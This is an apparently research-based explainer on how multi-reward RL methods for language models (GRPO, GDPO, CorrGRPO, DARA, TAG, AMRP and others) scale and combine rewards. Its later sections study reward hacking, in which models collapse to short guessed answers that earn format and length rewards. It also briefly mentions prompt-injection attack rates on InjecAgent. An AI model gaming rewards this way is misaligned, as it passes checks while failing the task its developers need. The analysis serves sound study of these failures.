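A developer can also combine these rules. For the online shop's assistant, the developer could award points for tone only after the order system confirms the correct refund, multiply the helpfulness score by the safety score on risky requests, and use a constraint to keep needless refusals below 2%. A gate suits the refund because a program can verify it exactly, and a constraint suits needless refusals because an occasional one is tolerable.

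## How the training algorithm changes a combined reward

A combination rule produces one number per response, but GRPO standardises that number within the group of responses to the same prompt before training on it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can hide how many objectives a response met and can cancel a weight that the developer chose.

### Passing two checks counts as one

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia showed the first problem in January 2026 with two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. Suppose the first rollout fails both checks. If the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts minus one. Dividing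 by the number of rollouts gives −1 and 1.)

GRPO still ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. But a response that passes both checks doesn't get a larger update than one that passes only one check on a different prompt.

Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately before adding. For reward $k$ and rollout $j$ of prompt $i$, it computes

$$A_k^{(i,j)}=\frac{r_k^{(i,j)}-\mathrm{mean}_i(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}_i(r_k)},\qquad S^{(i,j)}=\sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)},\qquad \hat A^{(i,j)}=\frac{S^{(i,j)}-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)+\epsilon},$$

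where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the two-rollout example, $S$ is 0.71 for passing one check and 1.41 for passing both.

The last step standardises over all prompts in the batch. The values of $S$ for each prompt already add up to zero, so this step only divides every advantage by the same number and keeps the ratio of two to one. It stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, the sum of four uncorrelated rewards would have twice the standard deviation of a single one. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge when they left this step out.

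### Results on tool calling

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on the ToolRL task, which adds a format score of 0 or 1 to a correctness score from −3 to 3. They trained with four rollouts per prompt for 100 steps. The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
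| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | **32.8%** | **80.7%** |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | **40.9%** | **82.2%** |

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would fix the two-rollout example, since passing one check would give an advantage of 0.5 and passing two would give 1. But in training, none of the five runs without the division learned the format. This is likely because the correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one. When four rollouts are equally correct but differ in format, GRPO's division enlarges the small difference in reward to a full-sized advantage. Without the division, the advantage stays small compared with those from differences in correctness on other prompts.

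GDPO distinguishes one success from two, and it also gives format as much influence as correctness. This experiment doesn't separate these effects. Running GRPO with the format score multiplied by six would help show which one produced the gain.

In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with software derived from GDPO's and a newer version of the leaderboard. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy from 48.5% to 50.4% and correct format from 81.0% to 97.1%. Nearly all of the format gain came from multi-turn tasks, where the format was correct 43.2% of the time with GRPO and 91.4% with GDPO.

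GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller on programming tasks. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four coding models with seven rewards. GDPO solved an average of 1.6 percentage points more problems than GRPO across four benchmarks with the largest model, but the two methods differed by less than 0.2 points with each of the three smaller ones.

### When separate advantages cancel

With two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards, GDPO provides no signal when every response in a group has the same total, whatever the group's size, because each reward's advantages are the negative of the other's. Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO can distinguish responses with equal totals, but it does not do so in their example. Three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's separate advantages are 0.58,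 0.58, −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15 for the second, which add up to zero for every rollout.

With three rewards, the advantages may not cancel. In the next example, the numbers in brackets are the standardised values.

| Rollout | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total | GRPO | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (0.87) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 1 | 0 | −0.13 |
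| B | 1 (0.87) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 1 | 0 | −0.13 |
| C | 0 (−0.87) | 1 (1.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 1 | 0 | **0.13** |
| D | 0 (−0.87) | 0 (−0.50) | 1 (1.50) | 1 | 0 | **0.13** |

GDPO favours C and D because they passed checks that fewer rollouts in the group passed. The developer gave all three rewards the same weight, so this preference comes from the algorithm. The preference may help the policy learn objectives it rarely meets, but with only four rollouts, chance partly determines which successes are rare.

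### How a weight can disappear

Suppose a developer defines the reward as a correctness score plus 0.1 times a brevity score, each either 0 or 1. On a hard prompt, none of eight rollouts is correct and one is short. The short one gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.0354. GRPO gives the short, wrong answer an advantage of $(0.1-0.0125)/0.0354\approx2.47$. With a brevity weight of 1, the short answer's reward, the mean and the standard deviation are all ten times as large, so the advantage is still 2.47.

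The weight cancels whenever only one component varies within a group:

$$\frac{w\,(r-\bar r)}{w\,\sigma}=\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

A component's weight affects the advantages only if another component also varies in the same group. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong and one is shorter than the other seven, which are equally long, GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of 2.47. The only correct answer among eight equally long ones would get the same advantage, so GRPO reinforces brevity on failed prompts as strongly as it reinforces correctness on others. Verma's search agent had the same problem on questions that it always got wrong.

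GDPO applies the weight after standardising, so a brevity weight of 0.1 gives the short answer 0.25 and a weight of 1 gives it 2.47. The batch step then divides both values by a number that depends on all the prompts in the batch. If every group in the batch looked like this one, that division would cancel the weight again and the advantage would be about 2.6 with either weight, but in a mixed batch most of the difference remains.

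### Other ways to set the scale

Several other methods change the same step. MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues published in September 2025, standardises each reward within the group and adds the results, like GDPO without the batch step. CorrGRPO (September 2026) keeps GRPO's weighted total minus its mean, but divides by

$$\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l\rho_{kl}}+\epsilon,$$

where $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group. A reward's correlation with itself counts as 1 if the reward varies and 0 if it doesn't.

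The table applies five methods to the two earlier examples, with the weight multiplied into the reward except for GDPO.

| Method | Passes one check | Passes both checks | Only short answer, weight 0.1 | Only short answer, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| GDPO before the batch step | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 2.47 |
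| CorrGRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.88 |

**MO-GRPO** corrects for differences in spread between rewards. In very large groups, it gives each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, whatever the reward's original scale. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation into Chinese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. Before training, 14.7% of Llama-3.2-3B's outputs were not in Chinese. Training with GRPO raised this to 68.7%, because text in other languages scored well for readability. Training with MO-GRPO instead lowered it to 5.6%.

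Fixing the scorer worked almost as well. When the team added a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, the failure rate fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. With this penalty, in comparisons against the untrained model's translations, a grading model chose GRPO's 71.5% of the time and MO-GRPO's 74.0% of the time.

In another test, on translation into Japanese, they estimated each score's mean and standard deviation once, from older data, and kept them fixed. This also prevented the reward hacking, and MO-GRPO was only slightly better. Putting the scores on a reasonable scale therefore seems to matter more than recomputing the scale for every group.

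Giving two conflicting rewards equal influence can also prevent the policy from learning much. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a score for staying close to a reference length. After MO-GRPO training, Qwen's reward-model score had gone from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. They regard staying near the starting point as the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer who wanted better answers would have gained almost nothing. The published method has no weights to favour one objective, though they suggest adding them for cases where priorities differ, such as safety and style.

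CorrGRPO corrects the size of the update for each prompt. It preserves small weights, as the table shows, and avoids counting the same success twice. If two rewards always agree, their sum varies twice as much as either one, but the divisor also doubles, so passing both checks is rewarded no more than passing one. With two rollouts, the formula can't distinguish two measures of the same quality from two different qualities that happened to improve together.

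Hu and colleagues show that CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages within a group by the same positive number. Apart from the KL penalty, each prompt's update therefore keeps its direction, and only the relative influence of different prompts changes. If readability varies far more than accuracy, it still mostly determines which of two translations of the same sentence scores higher.

The formula can also produce extremely large advantages. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct but long, and the other two are short but wrong, with weights of 1 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity. The two rewards have correlation −1, so the sum of the correlations is $1+1-2=0$. The correct answers score 0.45 above the average total, and the formula divides this by the tiny constant $\epsilon$. A developer would need to set a minimum for the divisor or cap the advantage.

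In the coding experiments, the average share of problems solved was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher with CorrGRPO than with GRPO, depending on the model. On tool calling, Qwen2.5-7B got every part of the call right in 67.6% of cases with CorrGRPO and 63.4% with GRPO, but the test set has only 80 examples, so the difference is about three examples. The effect was larger in tests where agents have to finish a task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On the InjecAgent benchmark, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 6.2% of the time after CorrGRPO training and 13.5% after GRPO training.

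**Density-aware aggregation**, or DARA (October 2026), corrects an imbalance that remains after GDPO's standardisation. Zheng and colleagues measure how much signal a reward provides by adding up its squared advantages. Each group in which a reward varies contributes $G-1$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts, and every other group contributes nothing. If reward $k$ varies for a share $\pi_k$ of the $B$ prompts in a batch, its total is

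$$E_k=B\,\pi_k\,(G-1).$$

DARA equalises these totals by multiplying each reward's advantages by

$$w_k=\min\!\Big(w_{\max},\sqrt{\pi_{\max}/\pi_k}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\max}$ is the largest share for any reward and $w_{\max}$ is a cap. Suppose correctness varies on 64% of prompts and format on 16%. The square root of 64/16 is 2, so the format advantages count double. The batch step then works as in GDPO.

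DARA mainly made learning faster. In the tool-calling task, the average format score during training reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. By step 100, DARA and GDPO were close, at 51.2% and 50.4% accuracy for the smaller model. Sampling more rollouts per prompt also helps, because their scores are more likely to differ. With the total number of responses fixed at 2,048 per step, GDPO learned the format slowly and inconsistently with few rollouts per prompt, but reliably with 16 or 32.

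DARA treats a reward that is too hard the same way as one that the policy almost always earns. Whether 1% or 99% of rollouts pass, the scores differ equally often, so DARA raises the weight by the same amount. In mathematics training with a limit of 4,000 tokens, this strengthened the length reward when the policy was already earning it almost every time. After 50 steps, DeepSeek-R1-7B trained with DARA exceeded the limit in 1.1% of test answers, compared with 6.8% with GDPO, but its accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 57.5% with GDPO. With a variant of DARA that strengthens only positive advantages, the model exceeded the limit in 3.7% of answers and reached 58.3% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also describe SA-MRPO, which instead lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum.

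### Choosing winners before training

Methods that train on preference pairs also lose information about the combined reward, even though they don't compute advantages. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) sample two responses from the current policy, score each with several reward models and add the scores with chosen weights. The response with the higher total becomes the preferred one in a DPO update. A lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 1, much as GRPO with a group of two rollouts produces the same pair of advantages whatever the gap between their rewards. Changing the weights therefore changes the label for a pair only if it changes which response has the higher total.

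Developers often have a separate set of human choices for each objective. The simplest way to train on all of them is to minimize a weighted sum of their DPO losses. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives a more exact alternative called MODPO, which trains the policy on choices about one objective and uses reward models for the others.

The derivation starts from the relation behind DPO, applied to the weighted sum:

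$$\sum_j w_j r_j(x,y)=\beta\,\big(d_\pi(x,y)+\log Z(x)\big),$$

where $d_\pi$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. Solving for $r_k$ and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$ and gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,[d_\pi(x,y_c)-d_\pi(x,y_r)]-\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\,[r_j(x,y_c)-r_j(x,y_r)]}{w_k}\right).$$

The second part of the numerator is the margin. It changes how much more probable the chosen response $y_c$ has to become, depending on how the two responses compare on the other objectives.

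Suppose responses are chosen for helpfulness, a reward model scores safety, and both weights are 0.5. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the first part is zero. Training then pushes the policy towards the chosen response with a strength proportional to one minus the sigmoid. This value is 0.5 if the two responses are equally safe, 0.12 if the chosen one scores 2 points lower on safety, and 0.88 if it scores 2 points higher.

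The loss pushes the policy towards the chosen response even when that response is dangerous. The policy learns to avoid dangerous responses because annotators sometimes prefer the safer one in similar pairs, and the push from those pairs is about seven times as strong. If annotators chose the dangerous response 73% of the time, the average push would be $0.73\times0.12\approx0.09$ towards it and $0.27\times0.88\approx0.24$ away from it. If they always chose the dangerous response, the loss would never push the policy away from it.

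Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on safety and on long answers to questions. It matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with a weighted sum of rewards, using about a third of the computation. Developers can reuse the reward models for different weights, but each new set of weights requires training another policy. The scale problem also remains, because doubling a safety model's scores doubles the margin.

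### Adjusting gradients that conflict

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduced RACO, a method that needs no reward models. RACO computes a separate DPO loss for each objective and then changes how the losses' gradients combine. In one experiment, the researchers took 92,858 pairs of summaries with human judgements of quality and counted the shorter summary in each pair as the winner on conciseness. The two objectives conflicted in 60% of the pairs, where people had judged the longer summary better.

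On each of those pairs, the gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions, so no update can improve both. But a batch also contains pairs on which the objectives agree, so some update direction may improve both losses over the whole batch. RACO searches for one in four steps.

1. It computes the gradient $g_i$ of each loss and their weighted sum, $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$.
2. Among all updates within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$, it finds the one that most improves the objective that gains least. The correction from $g_0$ to this update points along a mixture of the gradients with shares $p_i$.
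3. It limits each share to the objective's weight, $\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i)$.
4. It adds a correction of length $c\|g_0\|$ along the new mixture to $g_0$ and takes a descent step.

In an example with two model parameters, $g_1=(1,0)$, $g_2=(-0.5,1)$, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and $c=0.8$. The weighted sum is $(0.7,0.2)$. The table shows how fast each loss would fall per unit of step size.

| Update | Combined gradient | First objective | Second objective |
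|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.70, 0.20) | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| Correction without the limit | (0.50, 0.75) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correction with the limit | (0.74, 0.78) | **0.74** | 0.41 |

The weighted sum makes the second objective worse. The unlimited correction gives the second objective a share of 0.89 and improves both objectives equally, although the developer had given the first four times the weight. Limiting the second objective's share to 0.2 restores some of the first's priority. Part of the gain from correction comes from a longer step, since the corrected gradients are larger than $g_0$.

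Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning that the gradient of that loss is zero there. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a better final trade-off than adding the losses. Any advantage has to come from the path training takes. With a neural network, that path can lead to a different stationary point, or to a better model when training stops early.

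In the summarisation experiments, RACO achieved better trade-offs than both the weighted loss and AMoPO, another method without reward models. Safety training gave less consistent results. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 preferred RACO's responses in 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the competing method. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, it preferred them in 53% to 77%. GPT-5.1 put harmlessness first when judging, so these figures partly measure how well RACO protected the objective with the smaller weight. Limiting the shares helped most when the weights were very unequal and made little difference when they were equal. The team also had to tune $c$ for each family of models, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8.

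## When an easy reward displaces the main objective

A combined reward can rise while a model gets worse at its main task, even when every component measures something the developers want. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, using the sum of three rewards, each from 0 to 1, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

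The length limit was generous, with full reward for responses of up to 2,800 tokens. The reward then fell to zero at 3,000 tokens, where generation stopped. A response cut off mid-reasoning had no closing tags, so it lost the format reward too. The model could earn both rewards by stopping early and guessing. After training, its responses were much shorter, and its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5%.

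Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. Unlike ordinary reward hacking, it can happen even when every scorer is accurate, because the rule for combining the scores causes it. The policy can also get stuck, because it has fewer correct answers to learn from. If all problems were equally hard, the drop in accuracy from 0.258 to 0.090 would reduce the share of eight-rollout groups with at least one correct answer from 91% to 53%.

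The same thing happened in question answering with citations. The correct answer to one question was Rob Davies, and the response cited a passage that named him, but it described the Department of Trade and Industry and never gave his name. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, training with equally weighted rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8.

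### A model with an easy action and a hard one

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to a policy that chooses among three actions, one of which earns nothing. The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability $\eta$ it also earns the primary reward. The main action earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. When it doesn't earn both, it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing otherwise. A high $\eta$ means one behaviour often satisfies both objectives, and a low $\rho$ means the main task is hard.

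Suppose a combination rule $f$ pays the same for either reward alone. The easy action's expected reward then exceeds the main action's by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big],$$

which is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. With a plain sum, $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the easy action earns 1.10 on average and the main action 1.01. Yet the main action produces a correct answer 91% of the time and the easy action only 10%. The easy action wins because it never comes away with nothing.

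Li and colleagues prove that in this model GRPO's average update drives the probability of the easy action to 1 from any starting policy. The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives a higher combined reward for one success than for none, and never lowers it for an additional success. In one calculation, the policy began with a 45% chance of the main action and a 5% chance of the easy one. The main action became more likely at first because it did better than doing nothing, but the easy action eventually took over. The proof leaves out sampling noise and holds $\rho$ fixed, whereas a real policy can get better at the main task during training.

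### Wrong weights or failed training

Choosing the easy action is a mistake only if the developers care more about the main task. If they value the primary reward at $w_P$ and the auxiliary one at $w_A$, they should prefer the main action when $\rho\,w_P>w_A$. Developers who valued the two equally would want the easy action for any $\rho$ below 1. When an equally weighted sum of the rewards leads to short wrong answers, training may have produced the behaviour that this sum favours.

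Training can also settle on the easy action when the main action earns more reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, $\rho=0.3$ and $\eta=0$, the main action earns 0.27 on average and the easy action 0.10. But when Li and colleagues started GRPO from a policy that chose the easy action 60% of the time and the main action 10%, it ended on the easy action even with an auxiliary weight a thousandth of the primary one. This happens because group standardisation cancels the auxiliary weight on prompts where no rollout succeeds at the main task, so making the weight small doesn't help there. When training started from a policy that chose the main action 85% of the time, the same weights worked at $\rho=0.3$ but failed at $\rho=0.2$. Without the division by the standard deviation, the policy moved to whichever action had the higher expected reward.

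An experiment with Qwen3-4B shows both causes. The auxiliary reward was given for answers shorter than 200 tokens, and responses could be at most 512 tokens long. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four tries. The last two columns score every model under each weighting, using its measured accuracy and share of short answers, regardless of which reward it was trained on.

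| Training reward | Pass@4 | Accuracy | Short answers | Average tokens | Value at 0.5 / 0.5 | Value at 0.9 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 4.9% | 1.1% | 497 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Correctness only | **0.634** | **50.3%** | 19.9% | 310 | 0.35 | **0.47** |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 20.7% | 100% | 9 | **0.60** | 0.29 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 20.0% | 100% | 9 | **0.60** | 0.28 |
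| Brevity paid only if correct | 0.581 | 43.8% | 70.5% | 175 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Training with equal weights produced one of the two highest scores on the equally weighted reward, so the problem in that case was the choice of weights. The model trained with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scored 0.28 on its own reward, while training on correctness alone would have scored 0.47 on that same reward. The models trained with these two weightings had both learned to write a short template containing a guess. They still beat the untrained model, probably because the cap cut off most of the untrained model's answers.

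A small auxiliary weight can also work for one model and fail for another. In a separate test, a flawed check rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on this check, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached with correctness alone. Qwen3-1.7B reached only 0.040, compared with 0.481 with correctness alone, and nearly all its answers were negative. When the auxiliary reward was for brevity, the same weights failed for both models.

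Removing the easy reward later may not restore the main objective. In one run, a Lagrange multiplier rewarded brevity until half the answers were short, then fell to zero within about 20 steps. Training continued on correctness alone, but Qwen3-4B kept giving nine-token answers and finished with a pass@4 of 0.222. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse in the brevity test, and a coefficient of 1 kept the model from learning much.

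### Trust-anchored gating

Li and colleagues' remedy, trust-anchored gating (TAG), is a gate that pays auxiliary rewards only when the primary one succeeds. With one auxiliary reward, it is

$$R_{\text{TAG}}=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the three-action model, GRPO then converges to the main action from any starting policy, provided that $\rho>0$ and $\eta<1$. Compared with training on correctness alone, TAG cut average length by 44% in the brevity test and kept most of the accuracy. The value of $\lambda$ mattered little. On Qwen3-1.7B, values from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% from correctness alone.

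A long correct answer should still receive some reward. Li and colleagues also tried the minimum of the two rewards, which gives a reward only for answers that are both correct and short. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B collapsed to nine-token guesses, of which 20.5% were correct. With TAG, 33.2% of its answers were both correct and short, so training with the minimum had failed to find the answers that maximize it.

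The gate doesn't penalise short wrong answers more than long ones, and about 37% of the TAG-trained Qwen3-4B's answers were short and wrong. Rewarding brevity also reduced accuracy more on Llama models. The 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models both reached 76.6% when trained on correctness alone, but only 65.7% and 62.7% with TAG. Qwen3-4B did better in programming, where the auxiliary reward went to code that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Its pass@4 was 0.595 with TAG, 0.593 with correctness alone and 0.350 with equal weights. The average running time was 434 milliseconds with TAG, down from 486 with correctness alone.

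TAG includes a test for choosing the primary reward, which Li and colleagues call the anchor. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measure how far it moves from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$D_k=\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\log \pi_k(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]}{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\text{length of }y\big]}.$$

The reward with the smallest $D_k$ becomes the anchor. The idea is that the starting model almost never writes a shortcut such as a nine-token guess, so learning it moves the policy a long way. For Qwen3-4B, $D_k$ was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. Correctness had the smaller $D_k$ in all eight combinations of Qwen model and auxiliary reward with reported measurements, by a factor of 2.8 to 23.

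The divergence depends on which model's text it is measured on. On text from the starting model, it was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity the anchor. The starting model's text contains almost no nine-token guesses, so they barely affect this measure.

However, a small movement doesn't show that a reward is important. In the three-action model, fully learning an action moves the policy by $-\log\pi_0(a)$, where $\pi_0(a)$ is the action's starting probability. A format check that the model already passes 99% of the time would score about 0.01, so the test could easily rank it ahead of correctness. Developers who already know which reward is primary can skip the test and set the gate themselves.

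### When the length limit leaves room to reason

The collapse was much milder in GDPO's mathematics experiments. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 models with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, and let responses run to 8,000 tokens. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped at first. With GDPO, correctness then recovered and kept improving, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

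On the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly allowed longer answers. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect than lowering its weight.

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens |
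|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always paid | 53.1% | **0.2%** |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | **57.7%** | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, but more answers exceeded the length limit. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about 1.4 problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each. On four other benchmarks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.9. The gate also made the effect of the length weight more predictable. With the gate, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers.

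GDPO did well here, but MO-GRPO, which also standardises each reward separately, collapsed in Li and colleagues' brevity test. It left Qwen3-4B with a pass@4 of 0.217, no better than the plain sum of rewards. The length limits probably explain much of the difference. With GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B kept 99.8% of its AIME answers within 4,000 tokens and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy. Li and colleagues' limit was 200 tokens, which is far harder to combine with correct mathematics. When Qwen3-4B was trained on correctness alone, only 23% of its correct answers were that short.

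The three-action model supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues calculated MO-GRPO's behaviour numerically because their theorem doesn't cover it. With $\rho=0.9$ and eight rollouts per prompt, MO-GRPO abandons the main action if $\eta$ is below 0.18. Above that value, which action wins depends on the starting policy. With 16 rollouts, the number Liu and colleagues used, the threshold falls to 0.13. On harder tasks, where $\rho$ is 0.75 or less, the main action is unstable with eight rollouts at every $\eta$ up to 0.6.

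MO-GRPO also lacks GDPO's batch step, but that step only rescales the advantages, so its absence is unlikely to explain the collapse. The difference in starting models may matter more. DeepSeek-R1-7B already solved more than half of the AIME problems, while Qwen3-4B began with an accuracy of 4.9% under the 512-token cap.

Yuan and colleagues' experiment falls in between, with a limit of about 3,000 tokens. With fixed equal weights, accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% with GRPO and 52.5% with GDPO, so separate standardisation prevented most of the loss. PPO did slightly better, at 54.3%, but these are single runs, so small differences mean little. Training with GDPO under a 200-token limit would show more directly how much it protects accuracy.

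### Weights that change during training

Several methods avoid choosing fixed weights by adjusting them as training proceeds. Yuan and colleagues' method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives more weight to rewards that are low, variable or no longer improving. For each of $K$ rewards, it tracks a running mean $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_i$, then computes

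$$U_i=\mathrm{sp}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\Big(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}\Big)\,\mathrm{sp}(-k_p\Delta_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means and $\mathrm{sp}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$ turns any number into a positive one. Suppose three pass/fail rewards have stopped changing, with accuracy at 0.1 and format and length at 0.9 each. With the settings used for mathematics ($k_s=5$, $\lambda=1$), accuracy gets a weight of 2.84 and the others get 0.08 each. A wrong answer with perfect format and length then earns only 0.16.

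The table shows Qwen3-4B's average scores on the three mathematics benchmarks after GRPO training.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, accuracy counted double | 45.9 | **97.2** | **97.1** | **80.1** |
| AMRP | **60.7** | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP has the highest accuracy, but its average over the three criteria is lower than that of fixed equal weights. Its average is higher only if accuracy counts for more than about 51% of the total, with the rest split equally between format and length. Most people who need a solution would give accuracy more weight than that. But a program that can read only correctly formatted answers might not be able to use the additional correct answers AMRP produces.

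The accuracy figure may also be optimistic. When Yuan and colleagues varied AMRP's settings one at a time, the default gave the highest accuracy. The other settings ranged from 54.5% to 59.1%, so some left the model slightly less accurate than before training. With citations, AMRP involved less of a trade-off. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with AMRP than with fixed weights on both average correctness (65.7 against 37.4) and citations (85.4 against 81.0). AMRP added only about half a point when the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

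Lu and colleagues adjust the weights using gradients. For each objective, they compute the gradient $\nabla J_i$ and update

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\,\Big\langle\nabla J_i,\;\sum_k\nabla J_k\Big\rangle\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is now a learning rate and $\mu$ limits the size of the change. They then rescale the weights to add up to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others. When Qwen3-8B learned from rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of that weight moved to accuracy. With GRPO, the method averaged 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens, while three sets of fixed weights gave 83.0% to 83.6% with 831 to 861 tokens. Gains were limited on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

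The other method keeps the weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a larger number when a training step extends the Pareto front. With GRPO, group standardisation should cancel this factor, so it is unclear why the method would help in that case.

SAW, which He and colleagues developed, weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean over the batch, to reduce the noise from rewards that the policy has almost mastered. Suppose only the first of four rollouts earns a difficult reward. On an almost mastered reward, the first scores 0.05 below average, the second scores 0.05 above and the other two are average. Standardising each reward separately and adding the results gives the first rollout $1.73-1.41=0.32$ and the second $-0.58+1.41=0.83$, so a negligible difference on the almost mastered reward puts the second rollout ahead of the first.

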